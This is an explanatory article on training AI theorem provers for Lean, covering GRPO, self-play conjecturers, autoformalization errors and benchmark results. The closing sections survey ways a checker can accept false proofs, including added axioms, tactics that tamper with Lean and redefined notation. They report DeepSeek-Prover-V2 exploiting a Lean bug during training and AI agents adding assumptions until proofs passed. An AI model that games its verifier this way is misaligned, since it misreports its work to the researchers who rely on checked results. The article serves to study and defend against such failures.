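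Ren and colleagues focused on theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go but could prove in pieces. For each theorem, they combined the finished Lean proof with the informal reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had used to plan it. This gave them a few hundred examples of English reasoning followed by a Lean proof. They call these examples cold-start data because they give the model something to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, but it does not check the English reasoning, which may contain errors that did not affect the proof.

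The final model has 671 billion parameters and started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. It trained on the cold-start examples and a much larger set of proofs from expert iteration without written reasoning. As a result, it can either produce only Lean code or reason at length before writing a proof. The reasoning mode then went through reinforcement learning.

### Scoring a group of attempts

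Versions 1.5 and 2 both use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek first developed for informal mathematics. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, 32 in both versions. Each proof gets a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes a proof more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started.

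If 4 of the 32 proofs succeed, the mean reward is 4/32 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each successful proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each failed one has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The advantages of the 4 successes add up to about +10.6, which balances the total of about −10.6 for the 28 failures.

| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
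|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage, which is sensible because it shows the model something it can't yet do reliably. But if all 32 proofs fail, every reward equals the mean, so r − mean is always 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 32 proofs succeed, but in that case the model had little left to learn.

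Groups without a successful proof are very common on hard theorems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem will fail all 32 attempts in a group about 97 per cent of the time. Researchers call this problem sparse reward, and it is most severe on the theorems from which the model would learn the most.

The simplest remedy is to leave out theorems that the model has no chance of proving. Xin and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to about 4,500 theorems that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could already prove some of the time, and Ren and colleagues made a similar selection for V2. In each round V2 attempted 256 theorems and wrote 8,192 proofs, so including many hopeless theorems would have wasted a lot of computation. The drawback is that the model never practises on theorems far beyond its current ability.

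### Subgoals and self-made conjectures

Another remedy is to find easier theorems related to the hard ones, such as V2's subgoals. Ren and colleagues added each subgoal to the training problems in two forms, with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. In the example above, `h2` is harder to prove without `h1`, because the prover has to find the square itself.

DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2 per cent of miniF2F's validation problems, which the team used for training and kept separate from the test problems. The full 671-billion-parameter model solved only slightly more, so splitting theorems is a good way to obtain proofs of hard problems. It is less clear how much the extra exercises improved the final model, because Ren and colleagues don't compare it with one trained without them.

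A model can also generate its own training problems. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a model to play two roles, a conjecturer that proposes theorems and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on those of its earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove, so its conjectures get harder as the prover improves. This method proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in a large collection called LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.1 per cent for the best earlier result from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0 per cent of the miniF2F test problems. The improvement on LeanWorkbook is by far the largest gain from any of these remedies.

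But Lean can't judge whether a conjecture is worth proving, and a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty may produce hard statements that don't help train the prover. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in long training runs. The conjecturer began to write very long statements, more than 80 per cent of which claimed that one of several things was true ("A or B or C"). These were awkward enough to count as difficult, but practising on them did not help the prover with its target theorems.

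Their solution was to add a third role, which they call the Guide. For each theorem that the prover has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes a simpler related one. The Guide, a language model, scores the conjecture for relevance and clarity. If the prover succeeds in a proportion s of its attempts, the conjecturer receives

reward = (1 − s) × Guide's score,

or nothing if no attempt succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. A conjecture that the prover solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75 times its score from the Guide.

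Bailey and colleagues ran this on 3,323 theorems and fitted a curve to the results to estimate how many the system would eventually solve. Their estimate was 7 per cent higher than for reinforcement learning without conjectures. The Guide accounts for only a small part of this gain, since the system would eventually solve an estimated 67.1 per cent of the theorems with it and 65.5 per cent without it. Most of the gain came from showing the conjecturer a specific unsolved theorem. When it invented problems without seeing one, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

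They also tried keeping the conjecturer fixed during training, like the Gemini model that writes problem variants for AlphaProof's test-time training. This worked better than having no conjectures, but the prover soon mastered the kinds of problems the conjecturer tended to write and then had little left to practise on.

After about 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the 3,323 theorems than the full-sized V2 could solve with four attempts at each. This is impressive for a small model, but the comparison isn't fair, because the small model had trained on these theorems for almost 200 rounds and its total includes every theorem it had solved at any point.

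The Guide is a fallible judge, and a great attraction of training with Lean was not needing one. The Guide's mistakes do less harm than those of a judge that marks proofs, because Lean still rejects every false proof. If the Guide gives a useless conjecture a high score, the prover wastes some practice. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the Guide's score with a measurement of how training on a conjecture would change the prover's parameters. It rewards the conjecturer if this change points in the same direction as the change from training on a checked proof of a related theorem.

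### Credit for part of a proof

GRPO gives every part of a proof the same advantage. If a proof has 19 good tactics and one bad one, all 20 become less likely. Several researchers have tried to give the model more detailed feedback.

Early in reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 often planned a proof as a series of lemmas and then wrote Lean code that did not follow the plan. Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward, which penalized the model unless its final proof included all the planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figure for the gain.

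Lean reports where errors occur as well as whether it accepts a proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports to score individual tactics. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, while the tactic with that error and all later tactics score −0.1. The later tactics may look fine in isolation, but the model wrote them to continue a proof that already contained an error.

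The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each tactic's score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, so it is where the model chooses the kind of step to take. In the group with four successes, the mean is 0.125. The first token of a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.38 − 0.175, or about −0.55, and the first token of a faulty tactic gets about −0.60. This small difference remains when every proof in the group fails. The values are then −0.05 and −0.10, while plain GRPO would give 0 for both. Because both values are negative, the model learns to avoid faulty tactics more strongly than sound ones but gets no positive signal for partial progress.

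Kim and Yun tested the method on the model from *STP*. With 64 attempts per problem, its score on miniF2F rose from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for ordinary GRPO. On ProofNet the score fell from 19.1 to 19.0 per cent. The advantage over GRPO on miniF2F is about three problems out of 244, so the experiment supports the idea only weakly. It was also an easy test, because the training theorems came from a collection that already had proofs, whereas tactic scores should matter most on theorems where every attempt fails.

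A model trained only on the scores for individual tactics achieved 56.8 per cent, almost the same as before that training. Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may do nothing to advance the proof. The model still needs the reward for a complete proof to learn which valid steps are useful.

A learned reward model, which is a language model that judges how good a proof is, might be able to give a near miss more credit than nonsense. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models are good enough judges, using 250 pairs that each contained a correct Lean proof and an incorrect one. Some of the incorrect proofs had a single small change, such as the wrong assumption in one line. Others were long and looked sophisticated, included confident comments defending the error, or consisted of Python code instead of Lean.

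Each model saw every pair of proofs twice, once in each order, and scored a point only if it picked the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8 per cent. No specialized prover scored above 24.4 per cent, and the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 9.4 per cent. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn to produce correct proofs without learning to recognize errors, because training gives them little practice at recognizing errors.

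These results are evidence against replacing Lean's verdict with a model's opinion, which is unnecessary anyway because Lean can identify a correct proof at once. A reward model would be useful for ranking two *failed* proofs by how close they came, but the benchmark doesn't test this because every pair contains a correct proof. Ulusan and colleagues also did not train a prover with any of these judges, so whether a learned reward would help is unknown. But a model that can't reliably tell a correct proof from a flawed one is unlikely to be good at measuring how flawed a proof is.

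### What V2 achieved in 2025

V2's best scores were 88.9 per cent on the miniF2F test problems and 49 out of 658 on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems that its developers translated by hand into Lean and other formal languages. Both scores were records when DeepSeek released the model in April 2025. They required many attempts and depended heavily on the reasoning mode.

| Mode of the 671-billion-parameter model | Attempts per problem | miniF2F test, per cent | PutnamBench, out of 658 |
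|---|---|---|---|
| Lean code only | 32 | 73.8 | 9 |
| Lean code only | 1,024 | 76.7 | 16 |
| Reasoning first | 32 | 82.4 | 22 |
| Reasoning first | 1,024 | 86.6 | 49 |
| Reasoning first | 8,192 | 88.9 | – |

The reasoning mode writes about nine times as much text per attempt, so comparing equal numbers of attempts favors it. But it still solves more problems on both tests after correcting for length. On miniF2F, 32 attempts with reasoning use about 216,000 tokens per problem, while 1,024 attempts without it use about 780,000.

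It is difficult to say how much of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success came from the checker reward, because its reasoning mode learned its style from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and also went through reinforcement learning based on whether Lean accepted its proofs. Ren and colleagues do not report its scores before and after that last stage. At a minimum, the ability to reason in English helped the model a great deal in writing Lean proofs.

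V2 solved 10 of the 20 Olympiad problems in the miniF2F test set and only 12 of the 100 in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. The small version, writing only Lean code, solved 13 Putnam problems that the large one missed. According to Ren and colleagues, it often used a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets that was absent from the large version's proofs. Given the correct answers to 15 problems from a US high-school competition, V2 proved 6 of them. DeepSeek-V3, working in English, found 8 of the answers itself. Finding an answer is a different task from proving one, but V2 was evidently not yet ahead of the general-purpose model it came from.

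### From 49 Putnam problems to all 672

Several other teams were training provers to reason before writing Lean code. Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model, appeared in the same month as V2. Its developers created training examples in the opposite direction, starting with complete Lean proofs and matching informal ones. A general-purpose model then reconstructed the thinking that might have led from one to the other. Ren and colleagues list its score on miniF2F as 80.7 per cent with 8,192 attempts.

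Goedel-Prover-V2 soon reached 88.1 per cent on miniF2F with only 32 attempts per problem, nearly matching DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best score with 1/256 as many attempts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which relied heavily on Lean's feedback while working on a proof, reached 99.6 per cent. Kripner and Straka, who report both scores, consider miniF2F saturated. Provers that work tactic by tactic also improved. BFS-Prover-V2 scored 86.1 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model and 95.1 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs, similar to how DeepSeek divided the work.

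PutnamBench took a little longer to solve. When its developers introduced it to Lean users in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) reported that existing methods could solve just 1 of its 640 Lean problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 the following spring. Logical Intelligence reported that its Aleph system had solved 500 of 660 at the end of November 2025 (*Aleph prover*, 2025) and 668 of 672 by early January 2026 (*Aleph prover*, 2026). In August, the company reported that Aleph had solved all 672. By the end of September, five systems had full marks on the benchmark's leaderboard, in slightly different settings (*Numina Fuse*, 2026).

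These systems use far more computation on each problem than V2 did. Aleph takes about six hours and $74 per problem on average, and its most expensive proof cost $1,469. A typical proof uses about 18 lemmas. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes a system of cooperating AI agents that solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days. For the first problem, the system used 7 million tokens, compared with V2's limit of 32,768 per attempt, and wrote a 652-line proof with 23 theorems.

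The strongest systems of 2026 still write proofs as ordinary text, but they now test each draft in Lean, read the errors and revise. This gives them the main advantage of a tactic-by-tactic prover without its fixed search procedure. Some are specialized systems whose designers divided the work among planners, provers and reviewers. Others are general-purpose models with little more than access to Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its program, also called h1, lets a model edit a proof, see Lean's response and search Mathlib, and keeps the model working until the proof passes or the money runs out. The program does not tell the model how to plan or divide up a proof.

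| Test | A leading specialized system | A general-purpose model in h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | Aleph, 672 | GPT-5.5, 670 (672 with retries) |
| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, 6 problems | AxiomProver, 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 |
| FATE-X, 100 problems in advanced algebra | Leanstral 1.5, 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90 |
| FormalConjectures100-Solved, 100 research problems with known solutions | Google DeepMind's prover agent, 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78 |
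| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems at the level of doctoral exams | MerLean, 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 |

The systems in the table run on different underlying models, so the table shows the state of the art in 2026 but is weaker evidence of which design is best. Moalla and colleagues collected the specialized systems' results up to late August. Specialized systems still lead elsewhere. For example, Axiom Prover ranks first on Lean's leaderboard of difficult formalization problems, with 264 solved as of September.

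Moalla and colleagues also ran a more direct test of V2's central idea, dividing a theorem into lemmas. A system called Goedel-Architect draws up a network of lemmas for each theorem and assigns a separate agent to prove each lemma. This is a more elaborate version of what DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover did together. Using the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Goedel-Architect solved 597 of the PutnamBench problems at about $1.47 each, with four attempts and an informal proof to start from. The same model in h1 solved 598 at about $1.08 each, with one attempt and no informal proof. In 2025, dividing a theorem into lemmas required a planner, a prover and a program to pass subgoals between them. A general-purpose model can now do as well without these separate components, at least on problems of this difficulty.

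## How ordinary mathematics is translated into problems a checker can score

All these systems start from a theorem already stated in Lean. Training uses up such statements quickly, because a model learns little from theorems it always proves or never proves. Hubert and colleagues had only about 3,500 training problems translated into Lean by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted 256 theorems in each round of reinforcement learning, so it would have gone through 3,500 in 14 rounds.

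Problems in ordinary language are much easier to find than formal ones, so developers use autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Most use roughly the same method. A language model translates a problem into Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean checks that the statement compiles, meaning that every name in it exists and every type fits. A second model or a person then judges whether the translation means the same as the original. The developers discard translations that fail either check, train the translator on the rest and run it again.

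Lean can check whether a formal statement compiles, but not whether it means the same thing as the informal original, because the original is in English. This match in meaning is called statement fidelity.

### Where AlphaProof's 80 million problems came from

The AlphaProof team began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. For about 50 of them, the experts also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this pattern to write reasoning for the other translations, which gave the team about 7,000 examples for training a translator.

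The translator was then trained on problems that already had a correct Lean version. It translated each one repeatedly, and a version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove that the new statement was equivalent to the correct one. Successful translations were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This amounts to a checker reward for translation. However, any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so a prover strong enough to prove both could certify a bad translation of an easy theorem, which may be one reason to keep the prover weak.

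Before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts checked the translator's versions of 50 past Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems. They judged 60 per cent of the Olympiad translations and 64 per cent of the Putnam translations correct. Among the Olympiad problems, 81.3 per cent of the algebra translations were correct, but only 33.3 per cent of those in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject. The translations had already been through several filters, including a vote among multiple translations and quick attempts to prove or disprove each candidate.

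The team ran successive versions of the translator on about 1 million problems and kept an average of about 80 translations per problem, so that at least one was likely to be right. When a problem asked for an answer, they supplied plausible answers for the translator to insert. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What a mistranslation is worth

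AlphaProof could learn from wrong translations because Lean's verdict on them is still right. Kevin Buzzard gives a good example of a wrong translation in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean. With the letters changed and a disproof added, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n

theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat := by
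  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The definition resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows x, y and z to be 0. The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The disproof assumes the statement, applies it to x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, and uses the tactic `norm_num` to do the arithmetic that contradicts it. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would repair the definition.

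A prover can learn from this disproof as it can from any other, but the disproof is no evidence about Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some mistranslations are true statements, and these are more misleading than false ones, which can't be proved. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts by Kimina-Autoformalizer, a translation model, at an exam problem. The problem defines Sₙ as the sum of the first n terms of a sequence aₙ, gives the equation 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1, and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term exceeds the previous one by the same amount.

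In one attempt, the model listed "the sequence is arithmetic" among the assumptions, so a prover could finish in one step by repeating the assumption. In the other, it added up the terms from a₀ to aₙ₋₁ instead of from a₁ to aₙ. If a₀ = 0, the equation gives a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1/2 and a₃ = 7/6. The gaps between these terms are 1/2 and 2/3, so the sequence is not arithmetic and the claim is false.

Both versions are legitimate training problems, though the first is a poor one, and at worst they waste some computing. They are worthless as evidence about the exam problem, and the first is harmful because its proof compiles and appears to settle the matter. A translator that is wrong 40 per cent of the time can therefore be good enough to train a prover, but even a 4 per cent error rate may be too high for someone who needs to know whether a particular claim is true. Software specifications have the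 same problem.

### How many translations compile but mean something else

Mistranslations also distort the tests used to compare provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of them, Lean could certify a serious defect, such as a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction among its assumptions. These counts don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many of the other warnings are false alarms.

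Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translation that ignores these conventions can change a theorem without causing an error. Some faults make a problem easier and others make it impossible, so they can raise or lower a prover's score.

Among newly translated statements that compile, a large share can be mistranslations. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a result from the benchmark FormalMATH, in which a check of meaning rejected 60.7 per cent of the statements that compiled. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 statements from university textbooks to GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but two further checks, one by a pair of language models and one by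 human reviewers, together identified 54 of them as mistranslations.

One of these concerned the theorem that a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. GPT-5.2 left the condition that the matrices have inverses out of its translation. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption in the translation but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers who had not seen the models' grades gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

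Error messages from Lean helped with compiling more than with meaning. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the two model judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected for their meaning rose from 9 to 76, probably because a model can often get rid of an error by changing the claim.

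### Training translators and judges

Since Lean can't supply a reward for fidelity, researchers have used language models as judges. Mathesis is a translator that Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its provers. The reward is

r = r_compiles + r_meaning,

where each part is 0 or 1 and a language model decides the second. A statement that compiles but means something else still earns 1.

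In a second stage, the team gave a prover the translations that passed both tests and trained Mathesis to prefer the ones the prover could prove. Rewarding this is risky because leaving out part of the claim or adding an assumption usually makes a theorem easier to prove. On 488 problems from China's university entrance exam, the team's prover proved 18.0 per cent of the statements when Mathesis had translated them and only 13.7 per cent when human experts had, which gives some reason for concern. Yu and colleagues suggest that provers were less used to the experts' more elaborate style, but acknowledge that mistranslations their judge missed may explain part of the difference.

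LeanScorer evaluates how well a formal statement translates a math problem by checking each part separately. One language model breaks the original problem into its assumptions and conclusions, and another rates the translation of each as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. A single major inconsistency gives the whole statement a score of zero, and minor ones reduce the score.

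On translations that people had labelled, LeanScorer accepted 89 per cent of the correct ones, and 94 per cent of those it accepted were correct. A language model asked for a simple verdict accepted every correct translation, but only 73 per cent of those it accepted were correct. A third method, translating the Lean back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original, accepted only half of the correct translations, though 93 per cent of those it accepted were correct. LeanScorer also accepted some statements whose conclusion was `True`, with the real conclusion listed among the assumptions. Yu and colleagues excluded these from their proving results.

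In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the model that judges the translations. Human experts labelled 4,000 translations as right or wrong and explained their verdicts. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of 1 if it agreed with the expert's label and answered in the required format. The team tested it and other models on 250 correct translations and 250 incorrect ones, 50 of which did not compile.

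| Judge | Incorrect translations accepted, per cent | Correct translations rejected, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 24.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 76.4 | 23.6 |

After training, Qwen3-32B rejected more of the bad translations but also more of the good ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 accepted 76.4 per cent of both correct and incorrect translations, so its verdicts carried no information. It had been able to learn to prove statements in Lean, evidently without learning to judge whether they were translated correctly.

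The judge was still useful as a filter. Human inspectors checked Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations of 50 problems and found 38 per cent correct when it made a single attempt. Accuracy rose to 54 per cent when it retried until the statement compiled, and to 84 per cent when it retried until the CriticLean judge also approved. But many problems never passed the filter. In a sample of 500, the judge approved a translation for only 12.6 per cent at the first attempt and 52.8 per cent within 200 attempts.

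Peng and colleagues used this process to build a collection of 285,957 statements, which they describe as fully verified. About 70 per cent of the problems come from the competition forum AoPS. But in their own human evaluation, reviewers using a strict standard judged 73 per cent of the AoPS translations accurate, compared with 84 per cent of 50 statements from the older collection Lean Workbook. The new collection is larger and more varied, but these figures don't show that its translations are more accurate.

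Researchers can also test a judge on pairs of statements that experts have already matched. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026) collected 482 links that Mathlib's contributors had made between Lean code and the Stacks Project, an online textbook of algebraic geometry. They then used a search engine and a language model to look for unrecorded links. The model classified 108 pairs as exact matches in parts of the textbook that had no links, and human review confirmed 103 of them. In three of the five mistakes, the model had matched a theorem to a less general version.

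The model was much less reliable when the two statements were not exact matches. When it judged a Lean statement to be equivalent to the textbook's, or more general, it agreed with the experts' links only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because Mathlib's contributors often prefer to prove a more general theorem than the textbook does, and have no firm rule for when to link the two. Gießing and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee these cases.

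By late 2026 the best translation models had become better than some of the models used to judge them. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. About 95 per cent of the results compiled, and GPT-5.2, now acting as the judge, accepted 83 per cent. Two newer models reviewed its 54 rejections more closely and found only 4 real mistranslations. In most of the other cases, either GPT-5.2 had misjudged an unusual but correct translation or the textbook statement was faulty.

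As translators improve, a larger share of the translations a judge rejects are good, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are bad, that falls to 8 per cent.

The result for the two newest models is encouraging, but the textbooks are public, so the statements may have been in the models' training data. Also, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work.

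### Statements too long to read

A Lean expert can spot the error in the false Fermat statement in seconds. Statements from research mathematics are harder to check because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions they need, so a reader has to check those definitions too. In the same Xena post, from November 2026, Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

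His second case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. Axiom Math announced a formal proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

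He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning holds for many kinds of mistake. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a mistake that made the theorem weaker would not prevent a proof, so the proof would not reveal it.

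Sometimes the Lean code states a theorem other than the paper's main one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. The mismatch occurs in about 38 of these cases, or 13 per cent. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked Lean code could easily assume that its main theorem has been checked.

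The proving process can also alter a correct statement. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization, including the proofs. If the agents repeatedly failed to prove a theorem and decided that an assumption was missing, they could add it. All 20 projects compiled with no gaps. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the statements with the papers and found 21 of the 494 items unfaithful. In at least one, the agents had assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. Google DeepMind warns on *Formal Papers*, its website of AI-written formalizations, that people still need to verify that the statements match the originals.

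One way to avoid mistranslations is to settle the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection started at Google DeepMind, with 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors also prove simple facts about new definitions as tests, because these proofs would fail if the definition were wrong. The maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations so far.

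AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find mistranslations, so an unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement. Sometimes the original problem is at fault, as when several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question needed extra conditions, and mathematicians revised it. Mistranslation is less likely for the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations and so need few definitions.

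A statement that is already public is also harder to change to suit a proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force, its Lean proof used the statement from this collection with only technical changes. Readers could rely on a statement that others had written before the proof existed.

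## How a proof checker can accept a false proof

Even if a Lean statement is exactly right, a training program can reward a proof that does not prove it. The fault can lie in four places.

| Where the fault lies | What happens | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders and added axioms | The proof depends on a claim that nobody has proved | List the axioms behind the proof and allow only the standard ones |
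| Code that runs while Lean builds the proof | The file changes what a symbol means, or tampers with Lean | Recheck the finished proof in a separate process, against the original statement |
| The kernel | The kernel accepts a term that does not prove the statement | Use several independent checkers, or one with a proof of its own correctness |
| The reward program | The program counts a failed proof as a success | Pay only when the kernel has accepted the required theorem |

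Strictly speaking, only a fault in the kernel is a soundness bug. A single one can be enough to prove any theorem. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, the proposition that can never hold, one more short step proves any other statement, because everything follows from a contradiction.

### Placeholders and added axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but a proof file can add others. Any statement can be proved from a false axiom, or from two axioms that look harmless but contradict each other. *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the forum of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), lists libraries with incompatible axioms among past failures. It also mentions AI-generated proofs that used Rocq's equivalents of `sorry`. Such proofs are accepted unless somebody filters them out.

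Some shortcuts add an axiom without making it obvious. The Lean tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. This adds an axiom to the proof, and careless use of the tactic can prove `False`.

Listing the axioms behind a theorem catches all of these if the list is correct. In May 2025, during an online discussion of the prover by Ren and colleagues, Thomas Zhu found a version of Lean that listed no axioms for a theorem that relied on `sorry`. Lean still showed an error when it compiled the file, so a program that checked both the axiom list and the compiler errors would have rejected the proof.

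### Code that runs while Lean builds a proof

Tactics are programs, and Lean lets people write new ones in a proof file, so anyone who compiles an AI system's proof also runs its code. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before compiling it. He explains on Xena that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

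A file can also change the meaning of a statement without changing its text. In the 2025 discussion, David Xu redefined the notation for square roots just before a theorem, and Lean then accepted an absurd equation. A tool called SafeVerify caught the change because it compiles the required statement separately and compares the result with the theorem Lean stored, rather than comparing their text.

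Other tactics interfere with Lean itself. *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, another thread on the Rocq forum, mentions malicious Lean tactics that make Lean accept a false statement without adding an axiom that would reveal the trick. The remedy is to export the finished proof and check it in a fresh process, where the file's own code does not run. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might use such tactics.

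Zhu thought it very unlikely that a prover would learn to attack its checking program, because its training data contains no examples of this. Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model has certainly seen Lean code that runs operating-system commands. A prover might first call an outside program for a harmless reason, such as calculating a large number, and training would reinforce this if the proof succeeded. It could later use the same access to change the result of a test. Zhu accepted the criticism, but Meiburg saw no need to worry until a prover had called an outside program at least once.

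Ordinary bugs in the software around the kernel can be just as useful for cheating. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug let a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with Lean's check marks beside it, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

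### False proofs in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-documented case of a prover exploiting a fault during training. The small model found 13 extra Putnam solutions using an unusual technique that triggered a bug in Lean. The technique surprised Ren and colleagues, who described it as "skill discovery" and printed two of the proofs. Within a day or so of the release, Wang Jingting pointed out online that neither proof seemed to establish anything beyond trivialities.

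Both proofs used a tactic that searches the library for helpful facts. If the search cannot finish the goal, the tactic leaves a `sorry`, and Lean normally issues a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, certain proofs suppressed the warning and any later error messages. Lean then neither stored the theorem nor sent it to the kernel. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counts at least three such proofs, one of a miniF2F problem and two of Putnam problems.

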